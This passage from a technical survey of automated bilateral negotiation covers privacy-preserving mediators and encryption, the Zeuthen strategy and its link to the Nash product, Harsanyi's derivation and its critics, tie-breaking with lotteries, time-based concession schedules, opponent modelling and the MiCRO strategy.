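A monotonic concession protocol would make this defense harder to use, because random noise can push a bid below the previous one, which the protocol forbids. A buyer bound by the protocol could randomize only the size of its raises, and every bid would still be a lower bound on what it is willing to pay.

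### Mediators and encryption

*A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems* (Farhadi and Jennings, 2021) describes a trade-off between privacy and agreement. Agents that exchange no information keep their privacy but are unlikely to agree, while agents that reveal all their constraints have the best chance of finding the optimal agreement but lose all their privacy. The initial broadcast of 1989 takes the full-disclosure approach. This loss of privacy seems minor partly because Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents ignore past and future negotiations. But if a supplier shows a customer its true costs, the customer will still know them when the two meet again next year, whether or not they reach a deal this time.

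The agents can instead disclose their utilities only to a mediator. The mediator can tell a proposer whether an offer is legal, check concessions under either test, and settle the disputes that an ordinary observer cannot. But both agents must trust it to be competent and discreet. It is also the kind of central decision maker that Zlotkin and Rosenschein's distribution standard is meant to avoid, and it has enough information to choose a deal without further bargaining.

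If a mediator publishes only the list of deals in the negotiation set, without any utilities, each agent can still work out the other's ranking of them. Within the set, any deal that is better for one agent is worse for the other, so agent 2's ranking is the reverse of agent 1's. In the five-deal example, if agent 1 ranks the deals from d1 (best) to d5 (worst), it can conclude that agent 2 ranks them from d5 (best) to d1 (worst). These rankings are enough for either agent to make and check legal concessions, but not to follow the Zeuthen strategy.

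Encryption can produce such a list without revealing any agent's utilities. The protocol in *A Secure and Fair Protocol that Addresses Weaknesses of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2010) finds the Pareto optimal deals this way, then selects one by a fairness criterion instead of leaving the choice to a series of concessions.

A common technique is to split each number into random-looking shares. Suppose a deal is worth 7 to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Agent 1 splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 07. Agent 2 splits 6 into 81 and 25, which add up to 106, or 06. One server receives 62 and 81 and computes 43. Another receives 45 and 25 and computes 70. These results add up to 113, or 13, which is the correct total. Neither server sees either agent's utility, but the two servers can reconstruct both utilities if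 they collude.

Agents can still learn about each other's hidden utilities if they can see how the negotiation proceeds. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, examine an earlier protocol that changes a candidate deal one item at a time and, in its basic version, keeps each change only if total utility rises. The protocol conceals the utilities but shows everyone which changes are kept. If there are only two agents and one loses 3 from a change that is kept, it learns that the other gained more than 3.

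Sakuma and colleagues' version also conceals the candidates and comparisons, revealing only the final deal and its total utility. On a laptop, a negotiation among 17 agents took nearly three hours (10,659 seconds), compared with about 11 minutes (677 seconds) at the earlier level of privacy. For two agents, the main steps took about a minute. Two agents should not publish the total, because each could subtract its own utility and learn the other's.

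Two parties can also do without a mediator. In *Ransomware Negotiation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues apply garbled circuits to bargaining between the victim of a cyberattack and the criminals who have locked its data. One party encrypts a calculation, and the other carries it out without seeing the values inside. The mechanism can find a price without revealing what the data are worth to the victim or the lowest ransom the criminals would accept. If the talks fail, the criminals do not learn the victim's valuation, which they could otherwise use against the victim later.

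Agents can use encryption and still bargain over the price. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes a design in which the buyer's and seller's software agents first run an encrypted check of whether the buyer's maximum is at least as high as the seller's minimum. The check takes 120 milliseconds and stops hopeless negotiations before they start. It should run only once per negotiation, because a seller who repeated it with different minimum prices could narrow down the buyer's maximum.

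Other protocols need only rankings. *Design and implementation of privacy-preserving reconciliation protocols* (Neugebauer, Brutschy and colleagues, 2013) describes a task in which each party privately orders a set of options, and the protocol finds the common options that best satisfy their joint preferences. *Fair and Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Protocols for Reconciling Ordered Input Sets* (Neugebauer, Meyer and Wetzel, 2011) had proved such protocols private among parties that follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from it. *Privacy-Preserving Multi-Party Reconciliation Secure in the Malicious Model* (Neugebauer, Brutschy and colleagues, 2013) extended the protection to parties that break the procedure. Protection of this kind does not stop a party from entering a false ranking.

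Designers can also reward agents for disclosing a little information at a time. In Farhadi and Jennings's own mechanism, one agent proposes several agreements in each round and the others score them. Rewards in an artificial currency encourage truthful scores, and limits on the number of proposals per round control how much the agents reveal. In *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space*, Fujita (2011) gives agents that reveal more a better chance of representing the others in reaching an agreement.

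If agents rely on the own-side test alone, they need no declarations, mediators or encryption. Each agent consults only its own preferences, and the other learns only what the offers reveal. However, the other agent can prove a breach only when no possible preferences would make the offers consistent with the rule. It can object if the proposer returns to an offer after claiming to have conceded from it, or suddenly demands more on every issue. If the proposer gives up some of issue A and takes back some of issue B, the other agent cannot tell whether the proposer has conceded or demanded more overall.

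## Deciding who concedes, and by how much

An agent that knows which offers are legal must still decide in every round whether to concede and, if so, how far. Endriss points out that conceding too often or too much gives away utility the agent could have kept, while conceding too rarely risks conflict. Zeuthen proposed that the agents decide by comparing what each stands to lose. This comparison requires both agents' utilities, so we again assume that both agents know them.

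### The Zeuthen strategy

Let x1 and x2 be the agents' current offers. Agent 1's willingness to risk conflict, its loss from accepting the other's offer divided by its loss from conflict, is

Z1 = (u1(x1) − u1(x2)) / u1(x1)

A value near 1 means that agent 2's offer is hardly better for agent 1 than conflict, so agent 1 risks little by holding out. A value near 0 means that agent 2's offer is nearly as good for agent 1 as its own, so agent 1 would lose almost all of what its own offer is worth if the negotiation broke down. Agent 2's value, Z2, has the same form with the agents swapped. If an agent's own offer is worth 0 to it, the fraction is undefined, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein set the willingness to 1.

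An agent following the Zeuthen strategy first offers the deal it likes best. It then concedes whenever it is no more willing to risk conflict than the other agent, so both concede if they are equally willing. Each concession should be just large enough to make the other agent the less willing of the two, so that the other agent has to concede next. If several deals would do this, the agent offers the one it likes best.

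With the five deals used earlier, worth (10, 2), (9, 4), (7, 6), (5, 8) and (2, 9), the strategy produces this negotiation:

| Round | Agent 1 offers | Agent 2 offers | Z1 | Z2 | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d5 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 7/9 = 0.78 | Agent 2 |
| 2 | d1 | d4 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 | Agent 1 |
| 3 | d3 | d4 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/8 = 0.25 | Agent 2 |
| 4 | d3 | d3 | – | – | Agreement on d3 |

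In the first exchange, agent 2 needs to make only its smallest possible concession, to d4. This makes its terms much easier for agent 1 to accept, so agent 1's willingness to risk conflict falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and agent 1 must concede next. Agent 1 has to move more than one row. If it offered d2, its willingness would be 4/9, or 0.44, against 0.50 for agent 2, so it would still have to concede. Only an offer of d3 leaves agent 2 with the slightly lower value, and agent 2 then offers d3 too.

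The first comparison was close, but reversing it would not change the result. If d1 were worth only 1 to agent 2, agent 2's opening willingness would be 8/9, or 0.89, and agent 1 would have to concede first. Agent 1 would move from d1 to d2, agent 2 from d5 to d4, agent 1 from d2 to d3, and agent 2 from d4 to d3, so they would again agree on d3.

### Why the negotiation ends at the highest Nash product

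The deal d3 also has the highest Nash product in the table, 42. To see why the strategy leads there, rewrite the two values as Z1 = 1 − u1(x2)/u1(x1) and Z2 = 1 − u2(x1)/u2(x2). If all four utilities are positive, the following three statements are equivalent:

Z1 ≤ Z2

u1(x2) / u1(x1) ≥ u2(x1) / u2(x2)

u1(x2) × u2(x2) ≥ u1(x1) × u2(x1)

The last line compares the Nash products of the two offers, so the agent with the lower willingness is the one whose offer has the lower product. In the run above, the products were 20 against 18 in round 1, 20 against 40 in round 2, and 42 against 40 in round 3. A concession reverses the comparison if the new offer's product is higher than that of the other agent's offer.

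Endriss's slides conclude directly from this result that the final agreement has the highest product. That conclusion needs one more step, because the agents could make offers with ever higher products and still agree on a deal below the highest. *Spieltheorie in Multiagentensystemen* (game theory in multi-agent systems), a set of German lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, supplies that step, which the table can illustrate.

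Agent 1 opens with d1, which it prefers to d3. While its offer is better for it than d3, moving to d3 is a legal concession, and a sufficient one, since no offer by agent 2 can have a higher product. Agent 1 chooses the sufficient concession it likes best, so it may stop before d3 but never goes past it. Once agent 1 offers d3, it has no reason to concede further, because d3 has a higher product than any other offer. The same argument applies to agent 2, which starts from d5. Neither agent offers a deal worse for it than d3, so d3 is the only deal they can agree on. The negotiation cannot end in conflict before then, because in every round at least one agent has a willingness no higher than the other's and therefore concedes.

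The proof depends on how the agents open. Suppose agent 2 is eager to settle and opens with d2, which gives it 4, while agent 1 opens with d1. Agent 1's willingness is 1/10 and agent 2's is 2/4, so agent 1 concedes and adopts d2. The agreement has a product of 36, and agent 2 gets 4 instead of the 6 it would have had from d3. Dias and Vetschera note in *Multiple local optima in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* that an agent in this position would have to make a "reverse concession" to reach the best product. A monotonic concession protocol forbids that move, so the agent cannot correct an overgenerous first offer.

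Dias and Vetschera describe a harder case, in which the Nash product has more than one peak. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price between 0 and 1. The seller asks for 1 and an eager buyer offers 0.45. The seller comes down to 0.54, the buyer goes up to 0.47, and they eventually settle at 0.50, which is a peak of the product but not the highest one. The buyer could have regained the advantage by lowering its bid instead, but would not know this if it knew the utilities only for prices near its own offer.

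The product of the two sides' utilities provably has a single peak if each improvement in the price adds less utility than the one before, the usual assumption in economics. Trouble can arise when people judge a price against a target and feel any shortfall as a loss. In simulations, bargaining failed more often when the two sides' expectations were incompatible.

### Harsanyi's derivation

The proof establishes where the strategy leads if both agents follow it, but not why they should. Harsanyi derived the strategy from more basic assumptions about rational bargainers. Endriss's slides present the assumptions as four postulates:

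1. Symmetry: both agents follow the same strategy.
2. Perfect information: each agent correctly estimates the probability that the other will finally reject a given offer.
3. Monotonicity: the more an agent would lose by accepting the other's offer, the more likely it is to refuse, or at least it is no less likely.
4. Expected-utility maximisation: an agent concedes only if doing so gives it higher expected utility than holding out.

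Let p2 be the probability that agent 2 will reject agent 1's offer. If agent 1 holds out, it gets u1(x1) with probability 1 − p2 and nothing otherwise. If it accepts the other's offer, it gets u1(x2) for certain. Accepting is better when

u1(x2) > (1 − p2) × u1(x1)

which rearranges to Z1 < p2. An agent's willingness to risk conflict is thus a break-even probability: the highest chance of rejection at which holding out is still worth the gamble. When agent 1 offers d1 and agent 2 offers d5, agent 1 can hold out for 10 or accept 2. If agent 2 is 80% likely to refuse, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as accepting. Agent 2's break-even probability is 78%.

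This does not yet determine who concedes, because each agent's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do. Three combinations of choices are consistent. In two of them, one agent gives in and the other is certain to refuse. In the third, each agent refuses with a probability that exactly matches the other's break-even point, so both are indifferent between conceding and refusing. Expected utility alone does not determine which combination will occur.

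Harsanyi uses symmetry and monotonicity to determine which agent concedes. If both agents apply the same rule to the two willingness values, and the agent with more at stake resists more strongly, then the agent with the lower value concedes. When the values are equal, both concede, although this case needs a further version of the fourth postulate that allows simultaneous concessions.

The weak form of monotonicity above is not enough to reduce the three possibilities to one. When both agents are indifferent, agent 1 refuses with probability Z2, which does not depend on agent 1's own stake. Changing that stake never lowers the probability, so this case satisfies the weak form. To exclude it, the postulate must require that an agent's stake affect its resistance.

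A deeper objection to symmetry comes from the economist Schelling, who argues that the notion of rational expectations cannot support it in the solution of bargaining games. The Freiburg notes illustrate the difficulty with two agents who have the same five jobs to do, each costing 1. A job done by either agent counts for both, and they must decide how to divide a total saving of 5. Agent 1 demands the whole saving and never concedes, while agent 2 also opens by demanding all of it but then concedes the smallest possible amount in each round. Agent 1 ends up with 5 and agent 2 with 0. Agent 1 has nothing more to gain, and agent 2 would also get 0 from conflict, so neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. This outcome is as stable as an even split, and without the symmetry postulate, rational play under the protocol does not rule it out.

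Rasmusen's equilibrium model still gives the basic idea some support, without relying on Zeuthen's rule for comparing risks. In the model, players choose how tough to be, and tougher play makes a breakdown more likely. The player with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough, which pushes the players toward an even split.

Endriss raises a narrower objection to Harsanyi's calculation. It assumes that if agent 1 accepts x2, the agents adopt x2. But agent 2 may accept x1 at the same moment, and then a coin toss should decide. Accepting x2 is therefore worth

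p2 × u1(x2) + (1 − p2) × ½(u1(x1) + u1(x2))

Setting this equal to (1 − p2) × u1(x1), the value of holding out, gives a new break-even probability:

(u1(x1) − u1(x2)) / (u1(x1) + u1(x2)) = Z1 / (2 − Z1)

For d1 against d5, the break-even points fall from 0.80 and 0.78 to 8/12 = 0.67 and 7/11 = 0.64, and agent 2 still has the lower one. In general, Z/(2 − Z) rises whenever Z rises, so the correction never changes which agent has the lower value. Endriss also concludes that the more accurate assumption leads back to Zeuthen's comparison.

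### Looking only one step ahead

A more serious complaint is that the agents' calculation ignores the concessions still to come. At the start of the five-deal run, agent 2 weighs accepting d1, worth 2, against holding out for d5, worth 9. It then does neither and offers d4. An agent that could foresee the whole negotiation would know it would end at d3, worth 6, and would have no reason to compare 2 with 9.

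Saraydar's main criticism in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining* (1965) is that the theory holds over many rounds only for bargainers who "almost perversely" ignore the concessions they have already seen and consider no outcome short of total capitulation. An agent that has just seen the other side concede would normally expect it to do so again, which is a reason to wait. For other bargainers, in Saraydar's view, the theory describes a single round. His own model of the same type yields only a range of possible wages, bounded by the wages that maximise each side's expected gain from refusing to concede.

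Zeuthen's model also omits time. Bishop observed that Zeuthen was thinking of labour disputes, in which both agreements and conflicts last for a period. A strike may cost a month's wages and then end in a settlement, so refusing today's offer does not necessarily destroy the whole gain from agreement. Bishop therefore combined Zeuthen's theory with that of the economist John Hicks, even though Harsanyi had judged Hicks's theory much weaker. Dias and Vetschera also list among the model's limits that it ignores the cost of elapsed time and assumes that a rejected offer ends the negotiation.

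Part of this criticism does not apply under a monotonic concession protocol. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe Zeuthen's method as a decision by one player who assumes that conflict follows if nobody concedes in the current round. That assumption is usually false in a wage dispute, but the protocol makes it true.

Saraydar's point about memory still holds, since nothing in the protocol prevents an agent from expecting further concessions. The strategy is better understood as a procedure that two designers might program into their agents than as a description of how people reason. There is also little evidence on whether people behave as the model predicts. Dias and Vetschera note that it makes clear predictions about who concedes and how much, but they cite only one study that tested the model empirically.

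### Is the strategy stable?

In most rounds, an agent gains nothing by departing from the Zeuthen strategy while the other follows it. In the second round of the run, for example, agent 1 offers d1, agent 2 offers d4 and it is agent 1's turn to concede. If agent 1 refuses, agent 2 also stands firm, and the negotiation ends in conflict. If agent 1 offers only d2, agent 2 still stands firm and agent 1 has to concede again. If agent 1 offers d4, it gets 5 instead of the 7 it would have got from d3. According to the University of Freiburg notes, none of these departures benefits the agent, and neither does conceding out of turn.

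That is a weaker recommendation than it sounds, because many strategies could be stable, including lopsided ones. Endriss observes that any strategy without random choices is stable if a single departure from it always leads to conflict, since conflict is the worst outcome for everybody. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) goes further and holds that Zeuthen's theory needs external arbiters to force the players to follow it. In the rounds described above, an agent needs no arbiter if it already expects the other to follow the strategy. But the protocol gives it no reason to expect this, so the expectation has to come from elsewhere, such as a public agreement between the designers.

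The strategy fails in one situation, when two deals tie for the highest product. The two postmen with letters for the same two addresses face such a tie. Their possible deals save them (6, 0), (4, 2), (2, 4) or (0, 6) units of walking. Agent 1 opens with (6, 0) and agent 2 with (0, 6). Both have a willingness of 1, so agent 1 concedes to (4, 2) and agent 2 to (2, 4). Each then has a willingness of (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, so both concede again. Their offers cross, and choosing between them by coin toss saves each agent 3 units on average.

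Only one of them needed to concede, however. If agent 2 expects agent 1 to concede, it can repeat its own offer and get 4 for certain. Agent 1 can reason in the same way, and if both stand firm they get nothing. The last round is therefore a game in its own right, with these payoffs to agents 1 and 2:

| | Agent 2 concedes | Agent 2 stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 concedes** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
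| **Agent 1 stands firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this the game of chicken, or hawk–dove. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is to have each agent choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its choice. Let q be the probability that agent 2 concedes. Agent 1 then expects

3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from conceding

4q from standing firm

These are equal when q = 2/3. By symmetry, agent 1 must also concede with probability 2/3. Each agent then expects 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67, compared with 3 from the coin toss. The expected payoff is lower because both agents stand firm with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the Zeuthen strategy with this random last step the extended Zeuthen strategy, and prove that it is in equilibrium.

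More generally, suppose the tied deals are worth h to an agent if it gets its way and l if it does not. Each agent concedes with probability 2l/(h + l) and expects 2hl/(h + l). The probability of conflict is ((h − l)/(h + l))², so it grows quickly as the two deals become more unequal:

| Utility from the better and worse deal | Each concedes with probability | Probability of conflict | Expected utility | Expected utility from a coin toss |
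|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 4/5 | 1/25 | 2.40 | 2.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 5 and 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the case Zlotkin and Rosenschein use to introduce the problem, in which two postmen each have one letter for the same address, here 1 unit away. If the other agent concedes, standing firm yields 2 and conceding yields an average of 1. If the other agent stands firm, both choices yield 0. Conceding is never better and sometimes worse, so the only equilibrium that treats the agents alike has both of them standing firm. In this case the remedy for instability guarantees conflict, and each agent walks to the address with its own letter.

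The last round has two equilibria in which one agent stands firm and the other concedes, although the 1989 paper calls the random strategies the only equilibrium. In the payoff table, if agent 1 stands firm and agent 2 concedes, agent 1 gets 4 and would get only 3 by conceding, while agent 2 gets 2 and would get 0 by standing firm. Neither gains by changing, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The random strategies are the only equilibrium in which both agents behave the same way. The Freiburg notes acknowledge the two unequal equilibria but set them aside, because a mechanism should not favour either agent and the protocol does not allow side agreements.

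Yet the unequal equilibria never end in conflict, and the agents could use them fairly if they tossed the coin before the last round, instead of after it, to decide who concedes. The agent chosen to concede expects the other to stand firm, so it gains nothing by refusing. Each agent's expected payoff is 3, as under the original tie rule, but neither can now exploit the other.

Without such a device, agents that can propose only definite deals have to give up either efficiency or stability, as Endriss notes. The ordinary Zeuthen strategy always reaches the highest product but can be exploited in a tie, while the extended strategy resists exploitation but sometimes ends in conflict. The extended strategy, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein had proposed for definite deals, therefore does not fit the claim in their 1996 article that the protocol has, for every type of deal, an equilibrium strategy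 that yields agreement on the highest product.

If the utilities are irregular numbers, as in the five-deal table, usually only one deal has the highest product, so there is no tie. But ties arise easily when the agents have identical tasks. If two postmen have letters for the same set of addresses, swapping their shares of the work swaps their savings and leaves the product unchanged.

### Deals that include a lottery

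Zlotkin and Rosenschein's other remedy is to let the agents offer lotteries from the start. In what they call a mixed deal, the agents agree on a division of the letters and a probability p. They carry out the division with probability p and otherwise swap shares. An even chance of (4, 2) or (2, 4) is worth (3, 3) on average, with a product of 9 instead of 8. This removes the tie because the best deal now lies between the two that were tied, and both agents can propose it.

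An agent then gains nothing by refusing to concede in the last round. Suppose the agents bargain over the probability that agent 1 carries all the letters, in steps of one percentage point. Whoever carries everything saves nothing and the other saves 6, so each step transfers 0.06 units of expected saving. The agents open with (6, 0) and (0, 6), have equal willingness throughout and concede one step each per round. After 49 concessions each, agent 1 offers (3.06, 2.94) and agent 2 offers (2.94, 3.06). If both concede again, they agree on (3, 3). If only agent 2 concedes, they have not yet agreed, because agent 1 still prefers its own offer to (3, 3). But agent 1's offer now has the lower product, so agent 1 has to concede next, and they agree on (3, 3).

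The strategy's instruction to concede just enough has a definite meaning only because the step is fixed. If the agents could propose any probability, an agent facing a tie would have no smallest concession to make, because half of any step would also be enough.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that the Zeuthen strategy is in equilibrium when the postmen bargain over mixed deals, and that it gives both postmen the same expected saving. They also find that the postmen can always reach the highest product with an "all-or-nothing" deal, in which a weighted coin decides which of them delivers all the letters. In the example, a fair coin gives each postman an expected saving of 3, the same as a toss between the two ways of sharing the addresses.

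The two lotteries also differ in how long the deliveries take. If the agents share the addresses, the work takes at most 4 units of walking, including the return to the post office. If one agent carries everything, it takes 6. This makes no difference as long as the agent with no letters can go home. But if both agents must wait at the post office until the work is finished, the delivery time counts against both of them, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that the negotiation set then changes completely.

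Lotteries also require more of the agents than definite deals do. Each agent must care only about its average result, accept a draw that neither can rig, and carry out its part after losing. A firm may be willing to do that for one of a thousand small delivery jobs, but perhaps not for its only contract of the year.

### One round instead of many

The one-step protocol is a much simpler way to get the same result. Each agent names one deal, and the agents adopt the one with the higher Nash product. If the products are equal, they toss a coin. An agent's best strategy is to name the deal it likes best among those with the highest product.

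In the five-deal table, both agents name d3. If agent 1 named d2 instead, the result would still be d3, because d2's product is 36 and d3's is 42. In the postmen example, agent 1 names (4, 2) and agent 2 names (2, 4), and the toss gives each an average of 3. If agent 2 named (0, 6) instead, its product of 0 would be lower, so (4, 2) would be chosen and agent 2 would get only 2. Neither agent can gain by departing from the strategy, and no conflict can occur. The protocol is stable and efficient, takes a single round, and doesn't require the agents to propose lotteries.

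Zlotkin and Rosenschein came to regard the rounds as unnecessary. In their 1996 article, they analyse a class of product-maximising mechanisms, and their analysis applies whichever one the agents use. These mechanisms treat the agents alike, have a stable strategy and reach a deal with the highest product of the agents' utilities. If several deals tie, the mechanism must choose one with the largest sum of utilities, and may choose at random only if these sums are also equal.

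In the slides, Endriss asks why anyone should accept the one-step protocol. Its rule imposes the Nash product as the standard, and an agent that does not already regard this as fair has no reason to agree to it. Negotiating over many rounds with the Zeuthen strategy gives agents a reason for each concession, based on what they themselves stand to lose. In the 2006 paper, Endriss acknowledges that the monotonic concession protocol is not the best one available but defends it as a direct formalisation of how people naturally negotiate.

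That defence is fairly weak for software whose designers understand the mathematics. The Zeuthen strategy leads to the same deal as maximising the Nash product, so a designer who objects to the Nash product should object to the rounds as well. The defence is stronger where people have to approve the result. A manager may find it easier to accept a compromise after seeing the other side give something up than one produced by a formula.

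Another possible advantage is that each step needs less information. Dias and Vetschera, drawing on earlier work by Wagner, point out that the parties need only enough local information about each other's utility functions to work out the next concession. An agent in the one-step protocol has to find the highest product among all the deals, possibly very many, while an agent making small concessions can compare the current offers with a few deals close to its own. But local knowledge can leave the parties at the wrong peak, as the example of the eager buyer also shows. An agent may also still have to examine most of the deals in a large and irregular set to be sure of finding the smallest sufficient concession.

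Many rounds are therefore hardest to justify when agents know both sets of utilities, as the Zeuthen strategy requires, because they can calculate the outcome before they start. Agents without this information can still make offers and see how the other side responds.

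## Conceding without knowing the other side's valuations

An agent that knows only its own preferences can calculate just its half of the Zeuthen comparison. In the five-deal table, if agent 1 offers d1 and agent 2 offers d5, agent 1 can calculate its willingness to risk conflict, 0.80. Agent 2's figure of 0.78 depends on utilities that agent 1 cannot see, so agent 1 doesn't know who should concede next or how large a concession would be enough. Negotiating programs instead base their concessions on elapsed time, on an estimate of the other side's preferences drawn from its offers, or on how many concessions the other side has made.

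### Conceding on a schedule

Time-dependent tactics ignore the other side's preferences and lower the agent's demands as a deadline approaches. They come from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), whose *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* models programs that negotiate over providing a service. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use a version of the schedule in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*:

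target in round t = floor + (opening target − floor) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

Here T is the deadline and the floor is what the agent gets without an agreement. In each round, the agent accepts the other side's last offer if it meets the target. Otherwise, the agent proposes a deal worth the target or slightly more.

The parameter β determines when the agent concedes. Suppose a buyer values an item at $25, opens at $10 and has 20 rounds.

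| β | Bid in round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 | Round 20 | Price if the seller comes down steadily from $20 to $8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $10.01 | $10.47 | $13.56 | $25 | about $12 |
| 1 | $13.75 | $17.50 | $21.25 | $25 | about $15.50 |
| 5 | $21.37 | $23.06 | $24.16 | $25 | about $19 |

A small β gets the buyer a better price against a seller who concedes steadily, but not against one who also holds out. If both use a β of 0.2, they settle at about $15.50 in round 17, whereas if both used 1, they would reach the same price in round 8. A seller with an earlier deadline would have left by round 17. The bids follow the formula in Rani's simulations, with α equal to 1/β, so a seller who knows the schedule can work out the buyer's limit.

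A schedule can also be incompatible with a monotonic concession protocol. Suppose the agents in the five-deal table lower their targets to 0 over ten rounds, and each offers the deal worth least to itself that still meets its target. With a β of 1, they happen to concede alternately and agree on d3. With a β of 0.2, both targets fall by less than 0.001 after the opening offers, so both agents repeat their offers and the negotiation ends in conflict. Under this protocol, a patient agent needs an exception to its schedule that makes it concede before that happens.

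The target also doesn't determine which deal to propose when several are worth about the same to the agent. Sajja and colleagues' negotiator randomly changes the other side's last offer and proposes a result whose value to it falls within a small range above its target. This keeps its proposals close to something the other side has asked for, without estimating the other side's utilities. But if the range is wider than the drop in the target, a new offer can be worth more to the agent than its last one, which the own-side test forbids.

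### Inferring valuations from offers

An agent can choose better among such deals if it learns what the other side values. Most methods for learning this assume that the other side's utility is a weighted sum, with a weight for each issue and a value for each option on that issue. The simplest methods count how often the other side offers each option. The method in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) treats the most frequently offered options as the other side's favorites, and estimates the issue weights by comparing successive batches of offers. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a competition agent that updates a frequency-based model after each bid and uses it to decide when to concede.

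Hindriks and Tykhonov developed a Bayesian method in 2008. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the method starts from a finite list of possible utility functions for the other side, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities after every bid.

Suppose two agents are dividing goods A and B, as in the earlier two-issue example. Agent 1 thinks agent 2's weights on A and B are equally likely to be 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.8 and 0.2. Agent 2 first demands everything and then gives up half of A, which costs it 0.2 under the first pair of weights and 0.4 under the second. If agent 1 expects concessions of about 0.2 and considers one of 0.4 only a seventh as likely, the probability of the first pair rises from 1/2 to 7/8. Agent 1 can then estimate what its own possible offers are worth to agent 2:

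80% of B: 7/8 × 0.48 + 1/8 × 0.16 = 0.44

half of A: 7/8 × 0.20 + 1/8 × 0.40 = 0.225

Agent 1 should therefore keep offering B.

The accuracy of the inference depends on the guess about how fast agent 2 concedes. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) notes that the Bayesian method assumes a roughly constant rate of concession. If agent 2 cares mostly about A but is in a hurry, it may give up 0.4 at once, and agent 1 will draw the wrong conclusion. The own-side test helps a little, since each concession rules out some utility functions, but it does not determine the size of each concession.

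Another difficulty is the number of possible rankings. Five issues can be ranked by importance in 120 ways, and ten issues in more than 3.6 million. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) keeps the Bayesian update but adds evidence that a language model extracts from what the other side writes, which can narrow the possibilities sooner than offers alone.

An agent would also like to know things about the other side besides its preferences. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) points out that an agent that knew which offers the other side would accept could pick its own favorite among them, and one that knew the other side's deadline could judge whether stalling would work. Negotiators often keep their acceptance rules secret to prevent the other side from exploiting them.

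### MiCRO

MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, uses neither a schedule nor a model of the other side. Dave de Jonge introduced it in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022). Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) set out its rules in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*:

1. Before the negotiation, the agent ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself.
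2. On its turn, it compares how many different offers each side has made. If it has made no more than the other side, it proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.
3. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the lowest deal it is currently willing to propose.

It never proposes or accepts a deal worse than conflict. The agent needs only a ranking, not numerical utilities. MiCRO was designed for alternating offers, so in the five-deal table the agents take turns:

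| Turn | Agent | Lowest deal it is willing to propose | Other's last offer | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | d1 | – | Offers d1 |
| 2 | 2 | d5 | d1 | Offers d5 |
| 3 | 1 | d2 | d5 | Offers d2 |
| 4 | 2 | d4 | d2 | Offers d4 |
| 5 | 1 | d3 | d4 | Offers d3 |
| 6 | 2 | d3 | d3 | Accepts d3 |

They also agree on d3 if agent 2 starts. In a monotonic concession protocol, where agents make offers simultaneously, they would both propose d3 in the third round.

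MiCRO would comply with that protocol with one change, which is to repeat its latest offer while it waits. Without this change, an agent that has offered d1, d2 and d3 may repeat d1, which is a retreat under both tests. If the opponent never concedes, MiCRO concedes only once. Neither side then concedes further, and the protocol declares conflict.

### What the agents can no longer count on

In the five-deal table, MiCRO reaches the deal with the highest Nash product, but only because that deal happens to be in the middle. If d4 were worth 6 to agent 1 instead of 5, its product would rise to 48, and agents following the Zeuthen strategy would agree on it. Neither agent's ranking would change, so two MiCRO agents would still agree on d3, with a product of 42. No method that uses only rankings can find the highest product in both versions of the table, because the rankings are identical. Conceding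 on a schedule doesn't guarantee the highest product either, because the result depends on how quickly each side concedes.

If two MiCRO agents reach agreement and neither is indifferent between any two deals, the agreement is still Pareto optimal, meaning no other deal is better for both. Any such deal would rank higher on both agents' lists, so both would have proposed it already. When the second agent proposed it, the first would have accepted.

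The argument fails if either agent uses a different strategy. If the table also included a deal worth (6, 5), an agent that concedes on a schedule might propose it once its target had fallen to 6, even though d3 is worth (7, 6). If the other agent's target were 5 or less, it would accept, and both would get less than d3 would have given them.

The (6, 5) deal also shows why a sacrifice no longer reliably helps the other side. It comes right after d3 on agent 1's list, so if agent 1 works down the list, it will replace d3, which is worth 6 to agent 2, with a deal worth only 5 to agent 2. Agent 1 knows the new offer is worse for itself, but cannot know in advance that it is also worse for agent 2.

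MiCRO can even miss a beneficial agreement. Suppose prices run from $10 to $20 in whole dollars, the item is worth $12 to the buyer, and it costs the seller $8. The buyer can offer $10, $11 and $12 and then has nothing left to concede. The seller answers with $20, $19 and $18, then offers $17 and stops. Both would gain from a price of $10 or $11, but each is waiting for the other to make a new offer.

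### MiCRO in tournaments

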